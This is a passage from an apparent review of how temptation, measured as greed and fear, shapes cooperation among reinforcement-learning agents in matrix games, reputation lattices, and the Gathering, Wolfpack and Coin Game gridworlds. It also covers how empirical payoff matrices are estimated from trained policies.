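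Two such agents can still cooperate much of the time when both are learning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), each of two players has two dollars and decides whether to invest them in a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2. If the players split the pool equally, greed and fear are both 2 − g and the value of cooperation is 2g − 2. Normalised greed is therefore 2 when g is 1.2 and only 0.125 when g is 1.8. Cooperation appeared only at large values of g, where normalised greed is low.

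The cooperation came in cycles. When both players defect, their estimates for defecting fall quickly. Each agent updates only its estimate for the action it takes, so its estimate for cooperating stays the same and is soon the higher of the two again. The agents have no memory of their partner's actions, so this is not retaliation.

Agents that observe the last round can learn to base their next move on it. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), an agent playing against itself moved from always defecting to a policy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

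Suppose a player faces a Pavlov partner and is considering a single defection. It would receive T now, then P in the next round when both defect, and after that both would cooperate again. Cooperating throughout is at least as good if R + γR ≥ T + γP, or

γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) = Dg′.

Mutual Pavlov play is an equilibrium only if the discount factor is at least as large as normalised greed. In the cap game that minimum is 0.5, higher than the 1/3 needed against a partner who retaliates forever, because Pavlov punishes for only one round. If T rises to 5, the minimum becomes 1, which rules out Pavlov for any agent that discounts at all. A somewhat larger T therefore leaves the best policy unchanged until normalised greed exceeds the discount factor, at which point mutual Pavlov play is no longer an equilibrium.

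Whether agents find the policy depends partly on how they learn. With payoffs fixed and γ at 0.6, the self-play experiments reached cooperation more often when the learning rate and the amount of exploration were small, as the paper's theorem predicts. A small neural network also moved from constant defection to Pavlov. It first played a random opponent for 500 rounds and then itself, while its exploration fell from 0.5 to 0.01. Self-play probably makes coordination easier, because only one learner has to change its policy.

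Win-stay, lose-shift also explains why some pairs of Q-learners cooperated at a high level in the review by Zheng and colleagues, where normalised greed and fear were both 0.2. These pairs learned slowly and gave future rewards a lot of weight. Slow learners that gave future rewards little weight still cooperated at a low to moderate level. Defection took over completely where the agents overwrote their experience too quickly or were too short-sighted for either player's behaviour to be predictable.

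### Exploration under a shared policy

Weng and Lee's payoffs let greed (Dg) and fear (Dr) vary separately: R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + Dg and S = −Dr. But in their experiments they kept Dg and Dr equal, at values from 0.10 to 0.40.

Whenever Dg and Dr are both above 0, T > R > P > S, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Weng and Lee are therefore wrong to write that letting both parameters run from 0 to 1 covers every two-player social dilemma, since Chicken needs a negative Dr and the Stag Hunt a negative Dg. They describe the region where Dr exceeds Dg as resembling a Stag Hunt, but defection is still dominant there.

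Each agent observed its own last action and those of its four neighbours. The researchers trained the agents for 95,000 steps, then switched learning off and measured cooperation over another 5,000, averaging over 30 random seeds. Cooperation collapsed when agents explored a lot, but with little exploration it stayed high even when the payoffs favoured defection. Temptation made a large difference only when agents explored enough.

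The exploration rule helps explain the interaction. The agents used softmax selection, in which a temperature τ controls randomness. With two actions, the probability of taking the one with the lower estimate is

1/(1 + e^(gap/τ)),

where the gap is the difference between the two estimates. At the temperature of 0.1 that Weng and Lee used for measurement, an agent with a gap of 0.5 takes the worse action 0.7% of the time, and an agent with a gap of 0.1 takes it 27% of the time. With greed and fear both at 0.25, the average gap shrank towards zero as exploration during training increased. These agents were becoming nearly indifferent between the two actions, which is not the same as being drawn more strongly to defection.

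Two further experiments suggest that the payoffs are not the whole explanation. When agents could also observe the current temperature and the stage of training, cooperation held steady as exploration rose, even though the game was unchanged. Splitting the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own neural network, also weakened the effect of exploration. But the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee had to define collapse for them as cooperation below 15%, compared with 55% for agents sharing one network. Much of the cooperation in the main experiment may therefore depend on every agent using the same policy.

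Random networks in which every agent had exactly four neighbours behaved almost exactly like the grid, although the paper's abstract reports that random networks eliminated cooperation. In the results, cooperation was low throughout in the small-world network, which has mostly local links and some long-range ones.

### Reputation as a counterweight

In the deep Q-learning model from the review by Zheng and colleagues, the discount factor mattered greatly and the temptation factor b hardly mattered. This result seems to conflict with several lattice studies from 2026, in which agents earn a reputation by cooperating and lose it by defecting, and reputation is part of what they learn from.

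In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 agents on a lattice, each with its own table of Q-values. Greed and fear were both equal to b, and the value of cooperation was 1. An agent's reward combined its own payoff with the average payoff of its four neighbours, which counted for more when the neighbours had good reputations. The population could reach full cooperation for every b up to 0.42, but beyond that, cooperation collapsed abruptly. At b = 0.47, runs with identical settings ended with either about 80% cooperation or none, depending on the random starting conditions.

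The arithmetic behind the collapse is simple. By cooperating, an agent lowers its own average payoff by b and raises its neighbours' average by (1 + b)/4. If r is the neighbours' average reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1, cooperation gives the higher reward when

r > 4b/(1 + 5b).

Cooperation requires a neighbourhood reputation of 0.27 at b = 0.1 and 0.54 at b = 0.42. Agents start with an average reputation of 0.5, so at the higher value cooperation can spread only from clusters where reputation happens to be above average. If these clusters survive, they grow and the reputations around them improve; otherwise, the whole population ends up defecting. Reputation changes the reward from which the agents learn, although, as Zhao and colleagues stress, it leaves the payoff table unchanged. In a reputable neighbourhood, the temptation an agent experiences is therefore smaller than b and can even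 be negative.

*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a game with payoffs R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b, with b between 1 and 2, so the game had greed but no fear. Each agent's reward combined its payoff with its reputation, and agents with worse reputations than their neighbours explored more. When reputation had an intermediate weight, cooperation fell as b rose and then levelled off near 60%, with cooperators and defectors often alternating in a checkerboard pattern.

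That plateau may be partly due to how the researchers scaled the reward. They multiplied reputation by 4b to put it on the same range as the game's payoffs, so a larger temptation also brings a larger reward for a good reputation. On a perfect checkerboard, a cooperator surrounded by defectors earns nothing from the game and at most 4b from reputation, while a defector surrounded by cooperators earns 4b from the game and little or nothing from reputation. After weighting, both rewards are still proportional to b, so changing b doesn't affect which is larger. When reputation had full weight, nearly all agents cooperated whatever the value of b, but they were no longer learning from the game's payoffs.

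The three lattice experiments differ in what they varied and in what their agents could observe:

| Study | Normalised greed and fear | What each agent observes | Cooperation as temptation rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and Lee | Equal, 0.10 to 0.40 | Its own last action and those of four neighbours | Falls, and quickly once exploration is high |
| Zhao and colleagues | Equal, up to 1 | Number of cooperators among itself and four neighbours | Full up to 0.42, then collapses |
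| Li and colleagues | Greed from 0 to 1, no fear | Its own last action | Falls, then levels off near 60% at intermediate reputation weights |

### Why the results differ

The simplest way to reconcile these findings is that temptation often has a threshold effect. In Zhao and colleagues' model, temptation appears to have little influence when b is varied only from 0.1 to 0.4, but appears to decide the outcome when b is varied from 0.4 to 0.5. The review gives no range for b in the deep Q-learning study, which may have tested values on only one side of such a threshold.

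What agents observe probably matters too. In Zhao and colleagues' cooperative runs, agents learned to prefer cooperation whenever at least two of the five players in their neighbourhood had just cooperated. In the runs where cooperation collapsed, they preferred defection in every state. An agent that sees only its own last action can't respond to its neighbours in this way, so it needs some other reason to cooperate, such as the reputation bonus in Li and colleagues' model.

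*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) reports that cooperation on a lattice was negligible at discount factors of 0.7 or less, whatever the neighbourhood size. Faster learning reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods but increased it in large ones, where there are so many possible states that agents encounter each one too rarely for slow learning to work. Zhao and colleagues found cooperation at b = 0.42 only when agents learned slowly and valued the future highly, so the level of temptation that is too strong for cooperation probably depends on both the learning rate and the discount factor.

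More patience doesn't always help. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) also rewarded agents for a mixture of payoff and reputation, again in a game without fear. For one set of experiments they fixed b at 1.02, so normalised greed was just 0.02. Cooperation was still low when the discount factor was very close to 1, and also when the learning rate was close to 0. With so little greed and no fear, temptation is unlikely to explain these results. The researchers suggest that very patient agents give so much weight to distant rewards that the immediate advantage of a good reputation gets lost.

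Models also differ in whether agents learn from the same neighbours they play with. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a spatial structure supported cooperation among reinforcement learners only when these two groups overlapped. In Li and colleagues' network model, a little exploration helped cooperation slightly because agents could correct early misjudgements, but a moderate amount broke up cooperative neighbourhoods through random defections. When agents chose almost entirely at random, cooperation rose again to about 50%, the level expected by chance.

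## Temptation set by the environment in Gathering, Wolfpack and the Coin Game

In the lattice models, an experimenter raises the temptation by increasing b. A gridworld, where agents move around a map of squares, has no parameter that sets the temptation directly. The designer decides what an apple is worth, how quickly it grows back and what a weapon does. The payoff from defecting depends on these rules and on how well the agents have learned to play. To make defection more attractive, the designer has to change an environment parameter, which often shifts several of the four payoffs at once.

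Leibo and colleagues introduced two social dilemma games in 2017, Gathering and Wolfpack, and varied the games' parameters to see when learning agents cooperated. The Coin Game, from the same year, is simple enough that we can calculate its greed and fear by hand.

### Gathering

In Gathering, two players collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and then disappears for a set number of steps, the respawn time. Players can also fire a beam in the direction they are facing. Two hits tag a player, who then leaves the game for a set removal time. Tagging earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition while the other player is gone. A defecting policy fires often, and a cooperative policy collects apples without attacking the other player.

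Suppose apples are scarce: the map supplies one every ten steps, and either player could collect them all alone. If neither player attacks, each gets 0.05 apples per step. A player that spends ten steps aiming gives up 0.5 apples. If the attack then removes its rival for 25 steps, the player collects an extra 0.05 apples per step, or 1.25 in total, for a net gain of 0.75. If the rival is removed for only 5 steps, the player collects just 0.25 extra apples, for a net loss of 0.25.

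The tagged player loses exactly what the attacker gains in extra apples. A longer removal time therefore raises both the gain from tagging and the loss from being tagged, and so increases both greed and fear. Leibo and colleagues attribute the fear to the fact that two aggressive players tend to take turns tagging each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples, while a player that never fires loses at least as much time and never has the apples to itself.

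If apples instead grow back so fast that each player can collect one every ten steps whether or not the other is there, removing the rival gains nothing. A player who spends ten steps aiming misses one apple, so greed is negative. But a player who is removed for 25 steps now loses 2.5 apples, and firing back may still be worthwhile if it stops an aggressive rival from firing. Respawn time therefore has a clear effect on greed but a mixed effect on fear.

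Scarcity also makes cooperation worth less. The other player collects whatever a removed player misses, so two players who fight over scarce apples waste only the time they spend aiming. R − P is then small, so normalised greed can be very large even though the raw gain from a tag is about one apple.

### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, the two players are wolves chasing a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, it gets the lone reward if the other wolf is outside the capture radius. If both are within the radius, each gets the larger team reward. Leibo and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a lone wolf risks losing the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can protect it. The defecting policy is to hunt alone.

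A wolf that cooperates mostly gives up time. If a lone wolf needs 20 steps to catch the prey and waiting for its partner takes another 10, waiting earns more reward per step only if the team reward is more than 1.5 times the lone reward. Raising the team reward therefore lowers greed, because a wolf that doesn't wait for a willing partner gives up more. It has little effect on fear, because a wolf that waits for a partner who never comes wastes its time whatever the team reward is.

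The capture radius in Wolfpack affects both greed and fear. With a wider radius, a cooperative wolf that tries to stay near a lone hunter is in range more often, which raises S and lowers fear. Lone hunters also receive the team reward by accident more often, which raises T and P. If the radius covered the whole map, every catch would give the team reward and the two policies would earn the same amount.

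In this table, the greed and fear columns follow from the rules, and the last column gives the 2017 results.

| Setting raised | Greed | Fear | What agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple respawn time | Rises | Could go either way | More beam use |
| Removal time | Rises | Rises | More beam use |
| Team reward relative to lone reward | Falls | Changes little | More wolves per capture |
| Capture radius | Shrinks towards zero | Falls | More wolves per capture |

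### The 2017 experiments

Each agent learned independently, using its own deep Q-network to choose among eight actions based on its view of the map, which extended 15 squares ahead. The default network had two hidden layers of 32 units. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the agents in Gathering trained for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

Leibo and colleagues measured defection in Gathering by counting how often agents fired the beam and dividing by the time both players were in the game. In Wolfpack, they used the average number of wolves in range at each capture, which lies between 1 and 2.

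Agents in Gathering became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or the removal time was long, and less so where apples were plentiful or the removal time was short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where beam use changed later, it almost always rose. The paper is inconsistent about whether either condition was enough by itself, since it also says the aggressive settings combined scarcity with long removal. Based on the arithmetic above, some scarcity seems necessary, because an attacker gains nothing from a rival's long absence if it cannot collect more apples in the meantime.

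The wolves hunted together more often when the team reward was larger and when the capture radius was wider. Either they met first and then chased the prey together, or one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until its partner arrived.

Neither beam use nor the wolf count measures only what the agents had learned to prefer. Beam use includes shots that miss, and an agent that still explores at the final rate of 0.1 fires by chance on about 1.25% of steps, even if it has learned never to fire. The wolf count has a more serious problem because it includes every wolf inside the capture radius, so widening the radius raises the count even if the wolves move exactly as before. The result for the team reward is therefore better evidence than the result for the radius that cooperation responded to incentives.

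### Changing the agents instead of the game

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues changed the agents' discount factor, memory and network size.

Agents with a higher discount factor defected more in both games. This makes sense in Gathering because the benefit of tagging comes late. In the example with scarce apples and a removal time of 25 steps, the attacker gives up apples for ten steps and collects extra ones for the next 25. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra apples are worth 1.00 at the start of the attack and the lost ones 0.48. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra apples are worth 0.16 and the lost ones 0.33, so the attacker loses more than it gains. When apples were very abundant, even agents with a high discount factor didn't learn to attack.

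In repeated matrix games, patience discourages defection because defectors can expect retaliation. Leibo and colleagues' agents chose their actions from the current view alone, with no memory of who had fired at them, so they were poorly equipped to retaliate. Patience mainly made it easier for them to learn an attack whose reward comes later. It is less clear why patience increased lone hunting in Wolfpack, where waiting for a partner also delays the reward, and the paper does not explain this.

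By contrast, a larger memory reduced defection in both games. Each agent learned from a store of recent experience, which Leibo and colleagues call a batch. They increased it from 100,000 steps (about 100 episodes) to a million (about 1,000 episodes). They suggest that in Gathering, extra experience of the other player helps an agent dodge the beam more than aim it, and that in Wolfpack it gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to hunt together.

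Network size was the only one of the three factors that affected the two games differently. Larger networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of each behaviour, since larger networks made the harder one more common in both games. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival twice requires more attention to the other player than collecting apples peacefully, which requires almost none. In Wolfpack, hunting as a pair is more complicated than hunting alone.

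An agent with a small network might leave its rival alone in Gathering because it can't aim well enough to benefit from tagging. Its low beam use would then be easily mistaken for a weak response to temptation. Similarly, two wolves that hunt separately in Wolfpack may never have learned to hunt together, however large the team reward. To attribute a difference in behaviour to temptation, an experimenter has to compare agents with the same network, memory and discount factor. Even that may not be enough, because changing the map can also change how difficult each behaviour is to learn.

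### A Stag Hunt that is hard to learn

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) varied the difficulty while keeping the rewards fixed. Two agents moved on a 5×5 grid with a stag and two plants. Reaching the stag together gave each agent 25, reaching a plant gave 2, and reaching the stag alone gave −1. Greed in this Stag Hunt is −23 and fear is 3, so hunting is better if the partner hunts more than about 12% of the time.

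The experiment used eight versions of the game. The agents started in either fixed or random positions, and the stag's starting position was also either fixed or random. The stag then either moved towards the nearest agent or wandered at random. Independent agents trained five times in each version with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps.

In five of the versions, agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, all of which had a wandering stag, they almost always gathered plants instead. Training for 12 times as long and searching for better learning settings did not help. The agents did learn to hunt together when the researchers removed the reward for plants and deducted 0.5 per step during the first half of training. After the original rewards returned, the agents kept hunting together often enough to earn far more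 than they would have from plants alone.

With these rewards, hunting together is the risk-dominant equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, meaning the safer one when a player is unsure what the partner will do. Against a partner who is equally likely to hunt or gather, hunting gives 12 on average and gathering gives 2. Yasir and colleagues mistakenly describe the plant-gathering outcome as risk-dominant.

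The researchers also trained a single controller that moved both agents and maximised their combined reward. It did badly in the same three versions even though it had no partner to fear, which is another reason why fear is a poor explanation. More likely, the stag's random movement made hunting hard to learn, as Yasir and colleagues emphasise in their discussion.

### Later uses of Gathering and Wolfpack

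Nobody seems to have published a replication of the 2017 parameter sweeps, so the results rest on one set of experiments with networks that were small even then. Later researchers have mostly picked one setting and used the game to test something else. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) fixed the apple respawn time at 40 frames. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), where language models write the agents' policies, set both the respawn and removal times to 25 steps.

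Later use of Wolfpack has moved further from the original purpose. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) used it to test how well an agent works with unfamiliar teammates, rather than to study the conflict between hunting alone and hunting together. Each hunter next to a captured prey received 2 times the number of hunters there, so two hunters got 4 each and a lone hunter would get 2. This fixed the team reward for each hunter at twice the lone reward.

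*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) supports the claim that agents in Gathering can largely ignore each other. It paired agents that had learned in separate training runs. In Gathering, they earned only 0.3% less than they did with their training partners. In Laser Tag, another gridworld game, the loss was 34% on one small map and 72% on another. The paper presumes that Gathering needs no coordination. But it tested only one Gathering map, and agents that fight in similar ways might also be interchangeable.

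### The Coin Game

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) introduced Coins, now usually called the Coin Game, in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Two players, each with their own colour, move on a 5×5 board where coins of both colours appear. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

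We can estimate the four payoffs per coin if we make some assumptions:

- Each coin is equally likely to be either colour. This is the rule in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for learning agents.
- When both players want a coin, each is equally likely to reach it first.
- When only one player wants a coin, that player always gets it.
- Moving costs nothing, and coins appear at the same rate whoever collects them.

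Let c be the penalty for losing a coin of one's own colour. If both players cooperate, each takes half of the coins, so R = 0.5. If both defect, each still takes half, but each also loses a quarter of all coins, in its own colour, to the other player, so P = 0.5 − c/4.

A defector facing a cooperator takes every coin of its own colour and wins half of the races for coins of the cooperator's colour, so T = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The cooperator wins the other half of those races and incurs the penalty c for each one it loses, so S = 0.25 − c/4.

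| | Any penalty c | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greed (T − R) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fear (P − S) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value of cooperation (R − P) | c/4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Normalised greed and fear | 1/c | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the Coin Game, greed is 0.25 per coin whatever the penalty c, but normalised greed is 1/c. With the usual penalty of 2, the payoffs are those of the cap game divided by four, minus 0.25. A harsher penalty makes the dilemma milder on the normalised scale because it lowers the payoff from mutual defection. With no penalty, mutual defection is as good as mutual cooperation, so there is no dilemma.

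An independent learner might not respond to the penalty c at all. Taking a coin of the other player's colour gives it 1 however large c is, because the penalty falls on the other player. The learner is penalised only for its partner's actions, so a larger c gives it no direct reason to stop taking those coins and may only make its rewards noisier. The penalty matters if the partner retaliates. By the earlier formula, cooperation with a partner who defects forever after one defection requires a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + c) per coin, which is 0.33 for c = 2 and 0.2 for c = 4.

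Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of agents on each agent's own reward and another 100 pairs on the sum of both players' rewards. The agents trained on their own rewards ended up taking coins of every colour, while those trained on the sum took only coins of their own colour.

The scores that these two kinds of agent earned against each other imply whole-game payoffs of R = 68, S = −56, T = 109 and P = 2. Normalised greed is then 0.62 and normalised fear 0.88, both higher than the 0.5 in the idealised version. The difference would be explained if defectors won more than half of the races against cooperators for coins they both wanted. If a defector wins a share w of these coins and the penalty is 2, normalised greed is w and normalised fear is 3w − 1. Setting w to 0.62 gives greed of 0.62 and fear of 0.86, close to the actual values. This explanation is plausible because Lerer and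 Peysakhovich report that trained defectors grabbed coins very quickly, while the cooperators had trained with partners who never competed for their coins. An agent's skill can therefore change greed and fear even when the rules stay the same.

Altmann and colleagues published a different table for the game with a penalty of 2. They give R = 0.5 and P = 0, as here, but T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, which would make normalised greed 2 instead of 0.5. The table seems to count one coin for R and P but two coins, one of each colour, for T and S. Halving T and S gives 0.75 and −0.25, as in the idealised version. The difference matters because the published values make T + S equal to 2R, which would put the game exactly at the ceiling on temptation.

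The Coin Game remains a common benchmark. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside four matrix games to test opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to influence how its opponent learns. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* that very simple strategies can shape opponents in the Coin Game, and they consider it inadequate for studying behaviour that unfolds over many steps.

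Even in this simple game, how an agent learns to respond to the temptation depends on its partner. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained new, self-interested agents against partners with fixed strategies. The new agents learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated. Another partner kept estimating how much the new agent had gained in total by taking the wrong coins. Once the estimate passed a threshold, the partner defected for long enough to make the agent lose more than it had gained, then went back to cooperating. Agents trained with this partner learned to cooperate, although the coins and the penalty were the same.

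## Measuring greed and fear from trained policies

We can work out the Coin Game's payoffs by hand because its rules are simple. In Gathering and Wolfpack, a defector's payoff depends on how well the agents aim, dodge and hunt, so we can't calculate it from the rules alone. Leibo and colleagues instead estimated R, S, T and P by letting trained agents play one another. Garrido-Merchán (2026) writes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the dilemma in such games is "not assumed but measured".

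### The formal definition

Take a two-player Markov game and two sets of policies that don't overlap, one cooperating and one defecting. If a player follows policy π₁ from state s while the partner follows π₂, the player's long-run payoff is the expected discounted return

V(π₁, π₂; s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the player's rewards at each step. A cooperating policy πᶜ and a defecting policy πᴰ then give the four payoffs:

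- R(s) = V(πᶜ, πᶜ; s)
- S(s) = V(πᶜ, πᴰ; s)
- T(s) = V(πᴰ, πᶜ; s)
- P(s) = V(πᴰ, πᴰ; s)

The game is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs satisfy the four inequalities in at least one state. The label applies to the game together with the two sets of policies, so the same game might not qualify with different sets. The definition doesn't specify whether every pair of policies has to satisfy the inequalities. In practice, researchers average over many pairs.

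In some Markov games, greed doesn't have to be measured from trained policies because it is a number in the payoff table. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, assumes that actions never change the state and that rewards never depend on it. The state then only provides signals that the players can observe, such as a traffic light. In one version of Chicken, with R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, the light never shows green to both drivers. It can show red to both in at most a share 1/(1 + 2 × greed) of encounters, because otherwise a driver who saw red would do better to go. Raising greed from 0.5 to 1.5 cuts that limit from a half to a quarter. Gathering breaks both assumptions, since taking an apple removes it for a while and players are rewarded only when there is an apple to take.

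### From trained agents to a matrix

Leibo and colleagues' method comes from empirical game-theoretic analysis, which builds a payoff table from simulations when a game is too complicated to analyse directly. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2024), Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald trace the earliest published example to William Walsh's 2001 dissertation, which included a game about forming supply chains.

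Such a table covers only the strategies the researcher puts in. In one of Wellman and colleagues' examples, three bidders at a series of auctions each offer 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item is worth to them. Offering 30% is the only equilibrium. But the table includes no lower bid, so we can't tell from it whether 20% would have been better.

For Gathering and Wolfpack, the measurement goes as follows:

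1. Train agents in settings that favour opposite behaviour. In Gathering, cooperators come from maps with plentiful apples and short removal times, and defectors from maps with scarce apples and long removal times. In Wolfpack, cooperators come from games with a wide capture radius and a large team reward, and defectors from the reverse.
2. Sort the policies by a behavioural score, such as how often an agent fires. Those below a lower threshold count as cooperating and those above a higher one as defecting. Any in between belong to neither set.
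3. Draw one cooperating and one defecting policy for each player, and play an episode with each of the four combinations.
4. Repeat with new draws until the average return in each cell settles. The averages form the empirical payoff matrix.
5. Calculate greed and fear, and plot one against the other.

Leibo and colleagues repeated the last three steps for each setting of the game. They appear to have sorted the policies more simply than the definition suggests, since they describe the sets by where the agents had trained.

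They also describe filling the cells with the rewards from each episode, apparently without discounting. Leaving out discounting can change the sign of greed. In the earlier example of an attack over scarce apples, the attacker gains 0.75 apples in total but has a net loss with a discount factor of 0.9 per step.

The table below gives invented returns for episodes of 1,000 steps, based on the same arithmetic. A defector repeatedly spends ten steps aiming, then has the apples to itself while its rival is away. A player alone with the apples collects one every ten steps. Two peaceful players share that supply when apples are scarce, but each collects at the full rate when apples are plentiful. The returns involving attacks are slightly lower than these rates imply, to allow for apples that nobody collects.

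| | Scarce apples, removal for 25 steps | Plentiful apples, removal for 25 steps | Scarce apples, removal for 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| S | 27 | 27 | 65 |
| T | 70 | 70 | 32 |
| P | 35 | 35 | 16 |
| Greed | 20 | −30 | −18 |
| Fear | 8 | 8 | −49 |
| Type | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | No dilemma |

In the first column, R exceeds P and S, and 2R = 100 just exceeds T + S = 97. Greed and fear are both positive, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a normalised greed of 1.33 and a normalised fear of 0.53. Making apples plentiful changes only R, which makes greed negative. With a short removal time, R > S fails because a peaceful player does better against an attacker, who leaves it most of the apples, than against another peaceful player.

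The first column also shows why P exceeds S in Gathering. Each round of fighting lasts 35 steps. A player who never fires is removed for 25 of them and collects about one apple in the other ten. A player who fires back wins half the rounds and collects about 2.5 apples in each win, or 1.25 per round on average. This fits Leibo and colleagues' explanation that aggressive players take turns tagging each other. In this simplified version, fear is positive only if removal lasts more than about twice as long as aiming. If removal lasts between one and two times as long as aiming, greed is positive and fear is negative, which makes the game Chicken.

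### What the measurements found

In Gathering, most of the settings that produced a dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Wolfpack produced all three types. Some settings produced no dilemma, either because mutual cooperation didn't beat mutual defection or because there was neither greed nor fear. Leibo and colleagues plotted raw greed and fear without dividing by the value of cooperation, so the plot is a better guide to the type of each dilemma than to its strength.

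Yasir and colleagues used the same method on the three versions of their gridworld Stag Hunt in which agents had learned to gather plants. They used those gatherers as defectors, and agents that had first learned to hunt in the simplified game as cooperators. The team averaged 5,000 episodes per cell, and the figures below are also averaged over the two players.

| | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Normalised fear |
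|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the rules | 25 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −23 | 3 | 0.13 |
| Agents and stag start in fixed places | 15.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −13.3 | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| Only agents start at random | 10.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | −8.9 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Agents and stag start at random | 8.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | −6.5 | 1.5 | 0.24 |

All three are Stag Hunts, as the designers intended, but the measured payoffs are far from the rewards in the rules. R is well below 25 because the hunters often fail to catch the stag together. S is above −1, which suggests that a hunter paired with a gatherer ends up with a plant in roughly half of the episodes, so the "cooperating" policy isn't pure hunting. Although the rewards are identical, normalised fear is twice as high in the last version as in the first, mainly because its hunters are less successful.

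With 5,000 episodes per cell, chance variation between episodes matters little. If returns have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of greed or fear is about 0.1. Training may still have happened to produce unusual policies, and detecting that requires more training runs rather than more episodes.

### How far to trust the matrix

The result can depend on the behavioural score and the two thresholds, all of which the researcher chooses. If the defecting set also includes agents that fire only now and then, T will probably move towards R and greed will shrink, although the game hasn't changed. Leibo and colleagues say they had to use thresholds because cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree. A wide gap between the thresholds makes the labels harder to dispute, and researchers can move the thresholds to check whether the type of dilemma stays the same.

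*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead labels policies as cooperating or defecting by their effect on total reward, which must rise whenever an agent switches from a defecting policy to a cooperating one. An agent that rarely fires but also collects few apples might therefore not count as a cooperator.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) avoids labels by using the price of anarchy, which is usually the best achievable total reward divided by the total reward in the worst equilibrium. The paper calls a Markov game a social dilemma if this ratio exceeds 1. The ratio is 6/2 = 3 in the cap game and stays at 3 if T rises from 4 to 5, so it doesn't measure temptation. Computing it also requires finding equilibria, which is much harder in a gridworld than letting trained agents play each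 other.

Another problem is that the policies are scored in settings where they didn't train. In the invented example with plentiful apples, fear is 8 only because the defector keeps attacking at its own expense, as an agent trained under scarcity might. Agents trained among plentiful apples would have little reason to attack, so a cooperator would have little to fear. But if researchers retrained the agents in every setting, some settings would produce no defectors, and T couldn't be measured there. Using the same policies throughout also ensures that any change in the matrix comes from the rules. The method is therefore better for comparing settings than for predicting what agents will encounter in one of them.

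Pairing agents that never trained together can also distort the matrix. Agents in Laser Tag earned far less with agents they had not trained with than with their training partners. If cooperation in Wolfpack depends on similar shared habits, R will come out too low when the cooperators did not train together. Gathering seemed to be free of this problem, but the version in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* had no tagging, so the result applies only to agents that collect apples and cannot tag each other. Training against mixtures of other policies cut the losses in Laser Tag to between 5.5% and 15%.

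The weakness that matters most for temptation is that a trained defector may not be very good at defecting. The most a player could gain by abandoning mutual cooperation is

max V(π, πᶜ; s) − V(πᶜ, πᶜ; s),

where the maximum is over all policies π. Wellman and colleagues call this the player's regret. Measured greed replaces the maximum with the return of one particular defector, so, apart from sampling error, it can only equal regret or fall short of it. If a clumsy attacker in the first column of the invented table earned 48 instead of 70, greed would come out at −2 and the temptation would seem to have vanished.

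A researcher can narrow the gap by freezing a cooperator and training a new agent against it, which is an ordinary single-agent problem because the partner no longer changes. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this in the Coin Game, where new agents learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, point out that regret depends on which alternative policies are available, so they added a held-out set of policies from independent training runs. Even then, the estimate is a lower bound because training can miss the best response, as it did for Willis and colleagues in the game Externality Mushrooms.

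Regret can also include gains that do not come from defecting. Cooperators that trained among plentiful apples may be slow collectors when apples are scarce, and the best response to one of them might be to collect faster without firing. Researchers measuring greed should therefore search only among defecting policies.

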